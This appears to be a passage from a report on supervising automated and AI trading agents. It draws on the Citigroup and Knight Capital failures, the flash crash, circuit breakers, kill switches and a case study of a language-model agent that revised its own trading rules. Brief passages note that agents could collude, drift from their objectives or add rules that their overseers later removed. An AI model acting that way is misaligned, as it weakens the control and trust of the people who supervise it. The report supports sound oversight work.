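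A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every soft warning at once, and overrode them without scrolling down. A warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list, but it gave no figure because of the missing price data. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final box that did show the remaining total, about $196 billion.

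The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value. But they applied only to individual orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares, so the other 291 orders went through. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had no such limit. The FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident. New York's limit was $4 billion, nearly 70 times what the London trader meant to sell and less than 1% of what the trader entered, so it would have stopped the mistake without blocking the intended trade.

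A soft warning relies on the person who made a mistake to recognise it. This trader had just seen the expected number on the screen, and so had reason to treat the warnings as routine. The long list of warnings made the problem worse. A single line stating that the basket was 4,440 times the desk's $100 million warning level would have been much harder to miss. Firms should set hard limits for sizes that nobody could plausibly intend, and keep soft warnings for the few cases in which a trader may have a good reason to continue.

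If a person enters the wrong total when giving an order to an RL execution agent, a competent agent will carry out the mistake efficiently. Its uncertainty may stay low because each of the small orders it splits the total into can look like thousands it sent in training.

#### How the trader found the mistake

The team that usually monitored these orders was on leave. At 08:48, eight minutes before the trader placed the order, it had handed its duties to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. Within six seconds, the desk received 284 alerts, one for each order worth more than $25 million. Reading them at ten seconds each would have taken 47 minutes. The monitoring system showed that they all came from one trader, but the desk did not escalate them. As European share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause.

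A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team reported the incident by email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

Staff had also weakened the control that suspended trading in a share after a large price move. They raised its threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change until after the incident. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders.

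The trader found the mistake at 09:07, while using a separate risk system to check a junior colleague's work. The trader expected a position of plus $1.075 billion but saw minus $800 million, and the short position was growing rapidly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. A major European index had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

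The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000. The PRA's fine also covered weaknesses in the firm's trading controls going back to 2018.

### A language-model agent with and without approval

The Citigroup trader was checking a number, which a program could have done better. People may have more to add in judging whether a strategy still makes sense. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a language-model agent that traded a paper account and revised its own strategies. Each night it reviewed the day and could propose changes to its written trading rules. Code then checked each proposal, for example to make sure it didn't give the agent more authority.

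For about two and a half weeks, a human operator also had to approve each of these changes. For the next five weeks, changes that passed the code checks took effect automatically.

| | Human approval | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the agent proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Changes that took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Operator's vetoes | 2 | None possible |
| Rejections by the code checks | 0 | 0 |
| Time from proposal to decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About two minutes |

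The two totals aren't directly comparable, because 24 of the 56 automatic changes were on a second account, which tracked the operator's real holdings but could not send orders.

Both vetoes followed a rise in the price of semiconductor shares. The agent had been waiting for lower prices but now proposed buying near the current price. The operator thought the industry was cyclical and preferred to keep waiting. The proposals broke no rule, so no code check could have blocked them on those grounds. The vetoes show that a person can contribute a different view of the market, but Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so they don't show whether that view was better.

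During the automatic phase, the agent added 19 new rules. The operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang describes this as delayed oversight. With real money, though, the rules could have caused irreversible trades before the operator removed them. The removals don't prove that the rules were bad, since an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons. Four of the 11 removals involved the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night.

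The operator could also discuss changes with the agent in a chat, and changes proposed there always needed human approval. During the automatic phase, the operator approved 53 of the 57 changes proposed in the chat and rejected one, while newer versions replaced the other three. The high approval rate may mean that the proposals were good, especially as the operator had often helped to shape them, or that the operator didn't read them closely. A firm can test how closely a supervisor reads proposals by including some with known flaws. If the supervisor approves six of ten flawed proposals, the approvals provide little protection.

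#### Strategies that nobody was watching

In AllPath's most instructive failure, all four live strategies had the status "draft" for days. The program monitored only strategies marked "active", so their stop-losses, the rules that sell after a large fall, were switched off. No check caught the problem, and every screen displayed the strategies as normal until the operator found it by hand. The software now puts a permanent "not monitored" label on any strategy in this state.

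In another incident, the broker's system replied to five orders without giving an order number. The software recorded the orders as submitted, although no trades existed. The operator noticed while reading the agent's journal. In both cases, the software raised no alert, and the human supervisor caught the problem only by checking without being prompted.

This small case study had one operator, who was also the paper's first author, and no real money was at stake. The two phases took place in different market conditions and lasted less than eight weeks in total. The operator gave the reason for the vetoes from memory, two to three weeks later.

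The results may transfer poorly to RL agents, because AllPath's operator could read each proposed rule. Retraining an RL policy changes the numbers inside a neural network. A supervisor would learn very little by comparing the old numbers with the new ones, so they have to judge the new version by how it behaves in tests.

### What a supervisor needs at handover

When an agent hands over control, the supervisor may have been working on something else. Suppose a market-making agent's price feed becomes unreliable. A useful handover screen might show this:

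| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Position | 40 lots, against a limit of 50; matches the clearing firm's record |
| Open orders | One order to sell ten lots at 101; one cancellation not yet confirmed |
| Recent actions | The agent bought 30 lots in two minutes and sold none |
| Reason for the alarm | The agent's price feed is 2 above a second source |
| Safe options | Hold, hedge or sell gradually, with an estimated cost for each |
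| Authority | The supervisor may reduce the position; only the risk desk may restart the agent |

The position on the supervisor's screen has to be current and reflect any trades the fallback is already making. Suppose the firm holds 40 lots and the fallback is selling ten every 15 seconds when the supervisor opens the screen. A minute later, it has sold all 40. If the screen still shows 40 lots and the supervisor sells them again, the firm will have sold 40 lots that it doesn't own.

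AllPath's approval screens address a similar problem. They show the price when a rule was triggered, the current price and the difference between them. They also compare each change the agent proposes with the current version of the strategy, in case the strategy has changed since the proposal.

Supervisors can misread an open order when they don't see the orders related to it. In May 2018, a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring desk saw the rejected buy order first, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares of it to the exchange. It did not see the rejected sell order until the closing auction had ended. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost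 $2.7 million. According to the PRA, the monitoring system did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size, and the trader had not told the desk about the plan.

An alarm should give a reason that the supervisor can check. For example, "only ten of the last 20 orders filled, instead of the usual 16" suggests where to look, while "disagreement among the networks is 3.45" is of little use to a trader. Seeing the agent's recent actions also helps the supervisor judge whether the agent caused the problem or was reacting to it.

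Information is of little use to a supervisor who can't act on it. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for consultation. It defines meaningful oversight as requiring enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A supervisor who must find a manager before cancelling orders lacks authority, and one whose bonus depends on the agent's trading profit may have an incentive to let it keep trading. The FSB suggests rewarding supervisors for the quality of their oversight decisions and investigating those who approve everything.

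### Should firms keep a human in the loop?

A "human in the loop" usually means a person who approves each of an AI system's decisions before it takes effect. In 2026, regulators and firms increasingly questioned this safeguard, mainly because of AI agents based on language models. The Bank of England (2026) summarised discussions in which banks and insurers described agentic AI as a challenge to human approval. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. These firms have a commercial interest in oversight that needs fewer people.

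Some regulators have reached a similar view. Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action "is unlikely to be realistic" (Banking Exchange, *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*).

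The FSB still considers human approval of each decision appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for a health insurance claim. For highly autonomous systems, it describes a "human-in-command" who decides how much the system may do alone and sets its guardrails. It also accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring. That could help supervisors handle large numbers of alerts, if the monitor, like the gateway, has its own source of data.

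In October the FSB called for clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For example, a firm might let a trading agent sell up to $1 million of a company's shares on its own and require approval for more. Like the gateway's limits, this trigger would have to cover the agent's total sales as well as each order.

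Keeping people accountable makes sense even if they can't check every order, because someone has to decide how much the firm can afford to lose, pay for the controls and refuse to launch an agent that isn't ready. A program has no job or money to lose if those decisions are wrong. At Citigroup, for example, the trader's typing error was the immediate cause of the incident, but regulators fined the firm for missing limits, badly designed warnings and poor monitoring, all of which it could have fixed beforehand.

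Accountability can also assign blame without improving safety. A firm could name a supervisor for an agent, send that person 284 alerts in six seconds and hold them responsible for missing the important one. The FSB's emphasis on ability, authority and incentive addresses this problem well, but its practices are voluntary and it doesn't measure how well they work. A firm can measure this itself by giving supervisors simulated failures without warning, then recording how many they notice and whether they respond safely.

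## Why supervision can come too late in fast markets

Even a supervisor with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene may be too slow. A person needs many seconds to read an alert and find the cause, and an agent can send thousands of orders in that time. The delay is most dangerous in a crisis, when price data may be late, buyers are scarce and other firms may be trying to sell as well.

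### How a delay becomes a large position

Suppose a faulty agent sends 100 buy orders a second, each for $10,000, and every order trades immediately. It buys $1 million of shares a second until someone stops it. The times below are invented, but the first two stages together would meet the EU's five-second deadline for alerts.

| Stage | What happens | Time taken | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
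| Detection | A monitoring program recognises the unusual buying | 4 seconds | $4 million |
| Alert | A warning appears on a trader's screen | 1 second | $5 million |
| Understanding | The trader works out what the agent is doing and what it holds | 13 seconds | $18 million |
| Decision | The trader decides to stop the agent | 8 seconds | $26 million |
| Action | The kill switch blocks new orders and cancels open ones | 4 seconds | $30 million |
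| Exit | The firm sells the shares | 2 minutes | Zero |

The position when the agent stops is:

orders per second × value of each order × response time = 100 × $10,000 × 30 = $30 million

Faster alerts would not help much. Even if detection and the alert were instant, the agent would still buy $25 million of shares. If the trader instead took half as long to understand the problem and decide what to do, the total would be $19.5 million.

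A hard cap of $2 million on its position would stop the agent after 200 orders, which would take two seconds. The cap works this quickly because nobody has to understand the fault first.

A smaller position is also quicker to sell. At $250,000 of shares a second, the firm needs two minutes to sell $30 million but only eight seconds to sell $2 million. If the price falls steadily by 1% over those two minutes, the firm loses about $150,000 on the larger position and $670 on the smaller one. The larger loss is 225 times the smaller one because the position is 15 times as large and takes 15 times as long to sell.

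### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software fault led to a loss of more than $460 million at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The fault was in a conventional program, not a learning agent, but like an execution agent, the program split customers' orders into smaller ones. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident.

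Knight had updated the program so that its customers could use a retail-order service that the New York Stock Exchange launched that morning. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not tested the function again.

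In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to only seven of the program's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

#### Where the time went

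The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. By the time the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to customers' orders. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing positions came from.

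Staff looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made Power Peg run on those servers too. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight detected the problem very quickly but spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. Deciding sooner to remove the new code would not have helped. Disconnecting the program would have stopped the orders, even though nobody knew the cause.

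The failed repair is also a warning for any firm that plans to replace a faulty RL policy with its previous version. If the firm has since changed the order or units of the policy's inputs, the old version may misread them. The firm should test the old version with its current systems before relying on it as a fallback.

#### What the fault cost

The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies without owning them. The loss averaged roughly $170,000 a second over 45 minutes, although its final size depended on the prices at which Knight later closed these positions.

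Knight probably lost much of the money by buying at prices its own orders had raised and selling at prices they had lowered. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could block orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight also checked orders entering the program but did not compare them with the orders leaving it.

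Knight had an earlier warning about its controls in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges over the 2012 failure, in the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

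### How buyers disappeared in the 2010 flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The program that started the heaviest selling worked as its user had instructed, unlike the one that malfunctioned at Knight.

That program belonged to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". It followed this fixed rule and was not an RL agent.

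The rule was based on the assumption that the market could absorb more sales when volume was high. It sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if 10,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. During the worst half hour, volume in these futures was ten times the average, according to FIA. But much of this volume came from fast traders trading with each other. The regulators' joint report found that in one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

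Borjigin and He's shield, which capped an agent's sales at 10% of recent volume, has the same weakness. In a panic, it would allow the agent to sell more as volume rose, and its price limit would follow the market down.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every trade in the futures contract to study intermediaries, the traders who normally buy from sellers and resell soon afterwards. Over the four days examined, their combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The fastest intermediaries traded in much the same way during the crash as on the previous three days, but a slower group, which Kirilenko and colleagues call market makers, changed its behaviour.

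The fastest programs normally held small positions for short periods, and the sale was far too large for them to absorb. The crash could therefore have happened without any of them malfunctioning or switching themselves off. By 2:45 p.m., the buy orders left in the book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the total at the start of the day.

#### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, triggered the pause. One stop order can push the price down far enough to set off the next, and the exchange's system paused trading if such a chain would move the price by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent.

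During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to set a new price and reopened the market. Prices stabilised, and the futures soon began to recover.

Five seconds is too short for most people to understand what is happening, as the delay calculation showed, but it is a long time for a trading program. The pause gave buyers time to enter orders before the next stop order could trade. It probably worked because the shortage of buyers was temporary and no bad news justified such low prices. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the regulators concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

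The market was still fragile afterwards. FIA reported that spreads soon returned to normal but that the order book held far fewer orders than before. The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices. A supervisor who saw the futures recover could have restarted a share-trading agent too early.

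### Why a handover costs most in a crisis

The earlier threshold calculation allowed for a fallback that costs far more in a crisis, and the order book shows why it might. Suppose a market-making agent hands over 40 lots and the fallback sells them all at once. In a calm market, with a spread of 1 and a best bid for more than 40 lots, each lot sells for 0.5 less than the midpoint, at a total cost of 20.

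In a crisis, the spread might widen to 6, with buyers for only five lots at the best bid and five more at each price below it. The first five lots sell for 3 less than the midpoint, the next five for 4 less, and so on until the last five sell for 10 less. The total cost is 260, or 13 times as much as in the calm market.

A firm can reduce this cost by handing over control earlier, but will then have more false alarms. It can also keep the agent's inventory small at all times. With 10 lots instead of 40, the fallback would cost 35 in the same crisis. The agent would earn less on ordinary days, but the firm would not have to predict when the crisis will come.

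#### Late and misleading signals

The supervisor's information can also become more delayed. ForexLive (2010) reported that during the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by five to 20 seconds or more, while its private data feeds had an average delay of 0.008 seconds.

This creates a problem for a control that compares an agent's data with a second source. If the agent used the private feed and the second source was the public one, the control would detect a large difference and might stop the agent and hand over to a person looking at the older prices. The control should compare the time of each quote as well as its price to identify which feed is late.

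The systems that firms use to respond can also fail. According to WatersTechnology, two suppliers of trading technology, FIS and Trading Technologies, had outages at the peak of activity during a sell-off in US government bonds in spring 2025.

#### August 2024

A signal can mislead even when it arrives on time, as one did in August 2024. On 5 August, Japan's Nikkei share index fell by 12.4%. Before the US stock market opened that day, the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US shares, rose from its previous close of about 23 to more than 65. The VIX ended the day below 40.

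*Anatomy of the VIX spike in August 2024* (Todorov and Vilkov, 2024), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, attributed much of the early jump to how the index is calculated. The VIX uses the midpoint between the bid and ask prices of options, which are contracts that can protect investors against price falls. If the bid for an option stays at 1 while the ask rises from 1.2 to 5, the midpoint rises from 1.1 to 3, even if nobody trades. On the morning of the spike, few options were trading and market makers had widened their spreads.

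A supervisor that used the VIX as a trigger would therefore have reacted partly to other firms' caution. Wide spreads are a good reason to trade less, so the alarm would have been partly justified. But it would have overstated expected volatility and could have caused a firm to sell when selling was unusually expensive.

The Nikkei rose by about 10% the next day. A fallback that sold Japanese shares at Monday's close would have missed that recovery, but one that stopped buying and held its position would have benefited from it. Nobody could have known on Monday that prices would recover so quickly, and in a longer crisis selling might have been better. The episode supports the lessons of 2010 about unreliable signals and costly exits, but it does not show how RL agents behave.

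### When many firms' triggers fire together

A firm usually designs its handover on the assumption that the rest of the market will carry on as normal. This is reasonable when a software bug triggers the handover, because other firms are unlikely to have the same bug at the same moment. It is less reasonable when the agent's uncertainty triggers the handover, because unusual market conditions may make agents at many firms uncertain at the same time, even if the firms trained them separately.

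For market makers, the usual result would be fewer quotes. Suppose 20 firms each offer to buy 50 lots, and each withdraws when volatility passes a certain level. If one firm withdraws, 950 lots remain, but if all 20 use similar levels, a single price move can remove all 1,000. Each firm has reduced its own risk, but anyone who still needs to sell has lost those buyers, including other firms whose fallback is to sell their positions.

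A fallback that sells one firm's inventory can also activate other firms' fallbacks. Suppose ten firms hold 1,000 lots each, and each sells everything when the price falls to its own trigger. The triggers are 98, 97.5 and so on down to 93.5. The price then falls to 98 for an unrelated reason.

| What each firm sells | Price fall caused by each sale | Firms that sell | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
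| 1,000 lots in a normal market | 0.4 | 1 | 97.6 |
| 1,000 lots in a thin market | 0.6 | 10 | 92 |
| 500 lots in a thin market | 0.3 | 1 | 97.7 |

In the normal market, the first sale lowers the price to 97.6, just above the next trigger, so the second firm doesn't sell. In the thin market, it lowers the price to 97.4 and the second firm sells, which sets off the third, and so on. Different triggers don't prevent this chain, because each sale moves the price further than the gap between one trigger and the next. In this example, smaller sales prevent it, which is another reason to prefer partial responses to a full exit.

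No firm could find this problem by testing its own agent, because it doesn't know the other firms' triggers or positions.

Cryptocurrency markets provide a recent example of forced selling. Traders there often borrow to enlarge their positions, and exchanges automatically close positions whose losses grow too large. In October 2025, a wave of these closures wiped out $19 billion of outstanding contracts within 36 hours, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog. The blog describes the episode as mainly human-driven and suggests that similar AI agents could do the same damage in minutes. That suggestion is speculation, and a company blog is weak evidence, but the episode does show that automatic closures can trigger one another without any learning agents.

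Some evidence from simulation suggests that RL makes early exits more likely. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) describes an experiment in which AI investors decided whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Those trained by Q-learning, a simple form of RL, tended to withdraw too early, especially when conditions were uncertain. Such withdrawals put stress on a fund even when the economy is strong. The result may not apply to agents that trade in an order book rather than choose when to leave a fund.

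### Market-wide circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading for everyone at the same time. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it again. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

The main benefit of a halt is that it gives people time to act. In the earlier example, the trader needed 21 seconds to understand the problem and decide what to do, and in that time the agent bought another $21 million of shares. During a halt, the agent can't buy anything. Supervisors can check what their agents hold, compare their records with the exchange's and decide which agents to restart. Investors can find out whether there is any news, and buyers can enter orders before trading resumes.

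A halt can also cause problems. A market maker with 40 lots can't sell them until the market reopens, and may have to find money to cover its losses in the meantime. If a related market stays open, the selling may move there. An RL agent may also not have been trained on halts. For example, an agent trained only on data with trades in every minute might treat the halt as a very quiet market and misjudge how much it can sell afterwards. Firms can include halts in training or keep the agent switched off until normal trading resumes.

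Circuit breakers of this kind miss failures that hardly move the index. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales were almost equal in value, so their effects on the index would largely have cancelled out. The flash crash did not trigger the market-wide breaker of the time either, because it required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index. US exchanges later introduced pauses for individual shares and lowered the market-wide thresholds to their current levels.

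#### Rushing to sell before a halt

A circuit breaker can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund must sell its shares today. Selling them all now would cost 0.8% more than selling slowly. But if a halt comes first, the fund expects to get 3% less when trading resumes. It should sell now if the chance of a halt is above 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 27%. As the market falls towards the threshold, more funds have reason to sell at once, and their sales make a halt more likely.

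An RL execution agent could learn the same behaviour without anyone intending it. If its simulator includes halts and its reward penalises unsold shares, selling quickly near the threshold may earn the highest reward.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a magnet effect in a mathematical model. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their positions during a halt, so they become less willing to hold shares as the market nears one. This lowers prices, raises volatility near the threshold and makes a halt more likely.

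China's experience in January 2016 fits this explanation. Its new rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7%. The market closed early on 4 January, the day the rules took effect, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening. Regulators then suspended the rules. The gap between the two thresholds was so small that investors had good reason to sell as soon as the first pause ended. But they were also worried about China's economy and currency, so it is unclear how much of the selling the rules caused.

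The US evidence on circuit breakers is more favourable. The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although its members included the exchanges that run the system. The wider gap between the US thresholds may have helped.

The evidence supports market-wide halts as a last resort, provided that the thresholds are far apart. A firm can't rely on these halts to protect itself, because its agent could lose all the firm's money without moving the index by 1%.

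### What the Bank of England has proposed

The Bank of England has considered whether trading agents need their own market-wide safeguard. Its work mostly covers language-model agents, but its concern about many agents reacting in the same way also applies to RL policies.

Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), an April letter from the Bank of England to a parliamentary committee, stated that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but that the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, asked for further work on AI agents in payments and markets, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

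In the speech *Agents of change* on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in similar ways to the same triggers could make markets more volatile in a crisis, especially if their original objectives drift. In Breeden's view, regulators now have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

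Breeden suggested that researchers explore three possible remedies. Markets could become resilient enough to cope with the agents. Designers could include public policy goals in the agents' objectives. Or authorities could create safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In the speech, Breeden did not propose a rule or say who would operate such safeguards.

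Other officials at the Bank have since raised similar concerns. In September, its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's November assessment examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

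A kill switch that stopped only AI agents could do serious harm. Suppose AI market makers supply 60% of the orders to buy, and a fault in a few of them causes a crash. Switching them all off would remove those orders while everyone else could still sell. Halting all traders would avoid this imbalance. Stopping only the faulty agents would be better still, but the authorities would have to identify them within seconds, and Knight's staff couldn't identify a fault in their own program in 45 minutes.

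Changing the reward of market-making agents to discourage them from withdrawing their quotes in a crisis would make them lose more money when prices keep falling. A firm that did this alone would bear those losses while its competitors benefited from the calmer market, so regulators would probably have to require the change or pay for it.

#### Project Logos

The Bank is testing some of these ideas with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare the models with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. They want to know how the models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more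 or less alike.

The poster for the BIS's *Project Logos* adds that the researchers will study how the agents amplify market moves under stress and whether interventions can change their behaviour. They plan to produce a working simulation, a method for running experiments, observations of the agents' behaviour and ways to measure it. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and it has no published findings so far.

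The comparison with fixed rules is a good design because rule-based managers can also sell together. If both groups do this to the same extent, the cause may be the market or the constraints rather than the language models. The researchers could also run some simulations with a single language model and others with a mixture, to test whether variety reduces herding.

Simulated managers may still be a poor guide to a real market, where agents trade with people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that markets of language models did not behave like human ones, and advised against using them as a substitute for human data. This matters less for Logos's main question, because Logos is meant to study language models themselves, but it would matter if the researchers also used language models to play the human traders.

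Logos is also about portfolio choices, which managers may make over days or weeks. The project's description does not mention RL policies or order books. Its results could show whether language models tend to choose the same investments. Researchers would need a different simulation, with several firms' policies, their handover triggers and a realistic order book, to find out whether RL market makers would withdraw together within milliseconds.

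## How financial firms test, approve and monitor trading agents

A firm decides whether its own agent may trade, how much, and after which tests. Banks call this process model risk management. They keep a list of their models, have independent staff validate each one, approve it for a particular use and monitor the results. The law also requires firms that trade by algorithm in the EU or the UK to test their programs. Most of these rules suit software whose behaviour changes only when someone edits the code, but an RL agent's behaviour can change through retraining alone.

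### Which rules apply in late 2026

The testing duties in the European Commission's RTS 6 remain in force in the EU and the UK. The FCA has proposed to revoke RTS 8, a related UK standard on agreements between market makers and exchanges, and expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*.

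The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three regulators issued together on 17 April, replaced a 2011 document called SR 11-7. FMSB's review of AI in trading came out two months before the new guidance and cites SR 11-7. The new guidance is mainly for US banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

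The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. A bank would have a weak case for using this exclusion to exempt an RL trading agent. The footnote that makes the exclusion doesn't define "agentic", but the FSB uses the term for systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals made up of several tasks, which poorly describes a policy that turns order-book data into quotes. Banks must also choose suitable controls for any system the guidance leaves out. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three regulators would soon ask for information on how banks use AI. The request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

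The UK equivalent is the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), which sets out five principles for banks, building societies and some large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It remains in force. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified in April that firms receiving this permission for the first time have 12 months to comply. The FCA has no AI-specific rules but has indicated that it will publish guidance on good and bad practice around the end of 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

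Many electronic market makers are not banks, so the bank guidance usually doesn't apply to them. The FSB's sound practices are meant for every kind of financial firm. The FSB took comments on a draft until 22 July and published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version contains 12 voluntary practices, with additions on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, had told the FSB that the draft was clear but lacked enforceability and specific expectations. Its objection about enforceability still applies because the final practices are voluntary.

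### From proposal to approval

Suppose a London firm wants an RL agent to make markets in 20 shares, holding at most 50 lots of each. The firm might ask for this evidence at each gate:

| Gate | Evidence needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Proposal | A purpose, a list of permitted actions, named owners and a maximum acceptable loss |
| Independent validation | Good results from several training runs, on data that the developers have not used |
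| Simulation and stress tests | Losses within the maximum in past and invented crises, and no sign of manipulation |
| Conformance test | Correct handling of the exchange's data, trades, rejections and halts |
| Shadow running | Timely decisions on live data that match those of the tested version |
| Small live limits | Fills and trading costs close to the predictions |
| Each expansion | The same results at the larger size, and market impact close to the simulator's |
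| Retraining | A comparison with the last approved version, including in crises |
| Withdrawal | No orders, positions or working copies left behind |

The proposal creates an entry in the firm's inventory, the list of all its trading algorithms. FMSB recommends naming two people for each agent, one who owns the code and one on the business side who oversees its use and risk. For an RL agent, the entry should also record the reward, the training data, the simulator and the fallback, because changing any of them can change how the system behaves. A plain description of the intended behaviour also helps supervisors spot faults. For example, if the entry states that the agent withdraws when the spread passes 10 cents, a supervisor who sees it still quoting at a spread of 15 cents knows something is wrong.

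The firm should also decide in advance what would make it reject the agent. The FSB prefers firms to set thresholds before they see the results, where possible. Developers who choose thresholds afterwards may pick ones that their agent happens to pass.

#### What the validators do

People who did not build the agent should validate it. The Federal Reserve describes their task as "effective challenge", which requires expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank needs a model urgently, it can use it before validation, with tighter limits or closer monitoring.

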